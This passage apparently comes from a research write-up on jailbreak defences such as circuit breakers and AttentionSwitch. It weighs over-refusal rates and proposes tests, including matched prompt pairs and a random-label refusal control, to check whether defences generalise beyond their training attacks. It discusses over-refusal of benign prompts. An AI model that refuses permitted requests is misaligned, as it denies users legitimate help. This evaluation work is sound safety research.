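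A general tendency to refuse probably explains part of the success of circuit breakers. It explains AttentionSwitch's success less well, because the version trained only on plain harmful requests let 98.52% of benign prompts through and had an over-refusal rate of 10.32%, about the same as the version trained on all three kinds. This is the best evidence here that a defence can learn something more general than the form of its training attacks.

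A more direct test would ask a model the same harmless questions with and without the strings or framings from its training attacks. XSTest comes close for fiction, but its prompts aren't matched pairs. It would also help to train a separate model on each type of attack and test every model on all of them, because Chen and colleagues added attacks in only one order.

The random-label control could also be applied to language models. A researcher would train a model to refuse a random half of a set of harmless requests and answer the rest, using the usual number of passes over the data. The better the model fitted this random split, the weaker a high refusal rate on training prompts would be as evidence of robustness.
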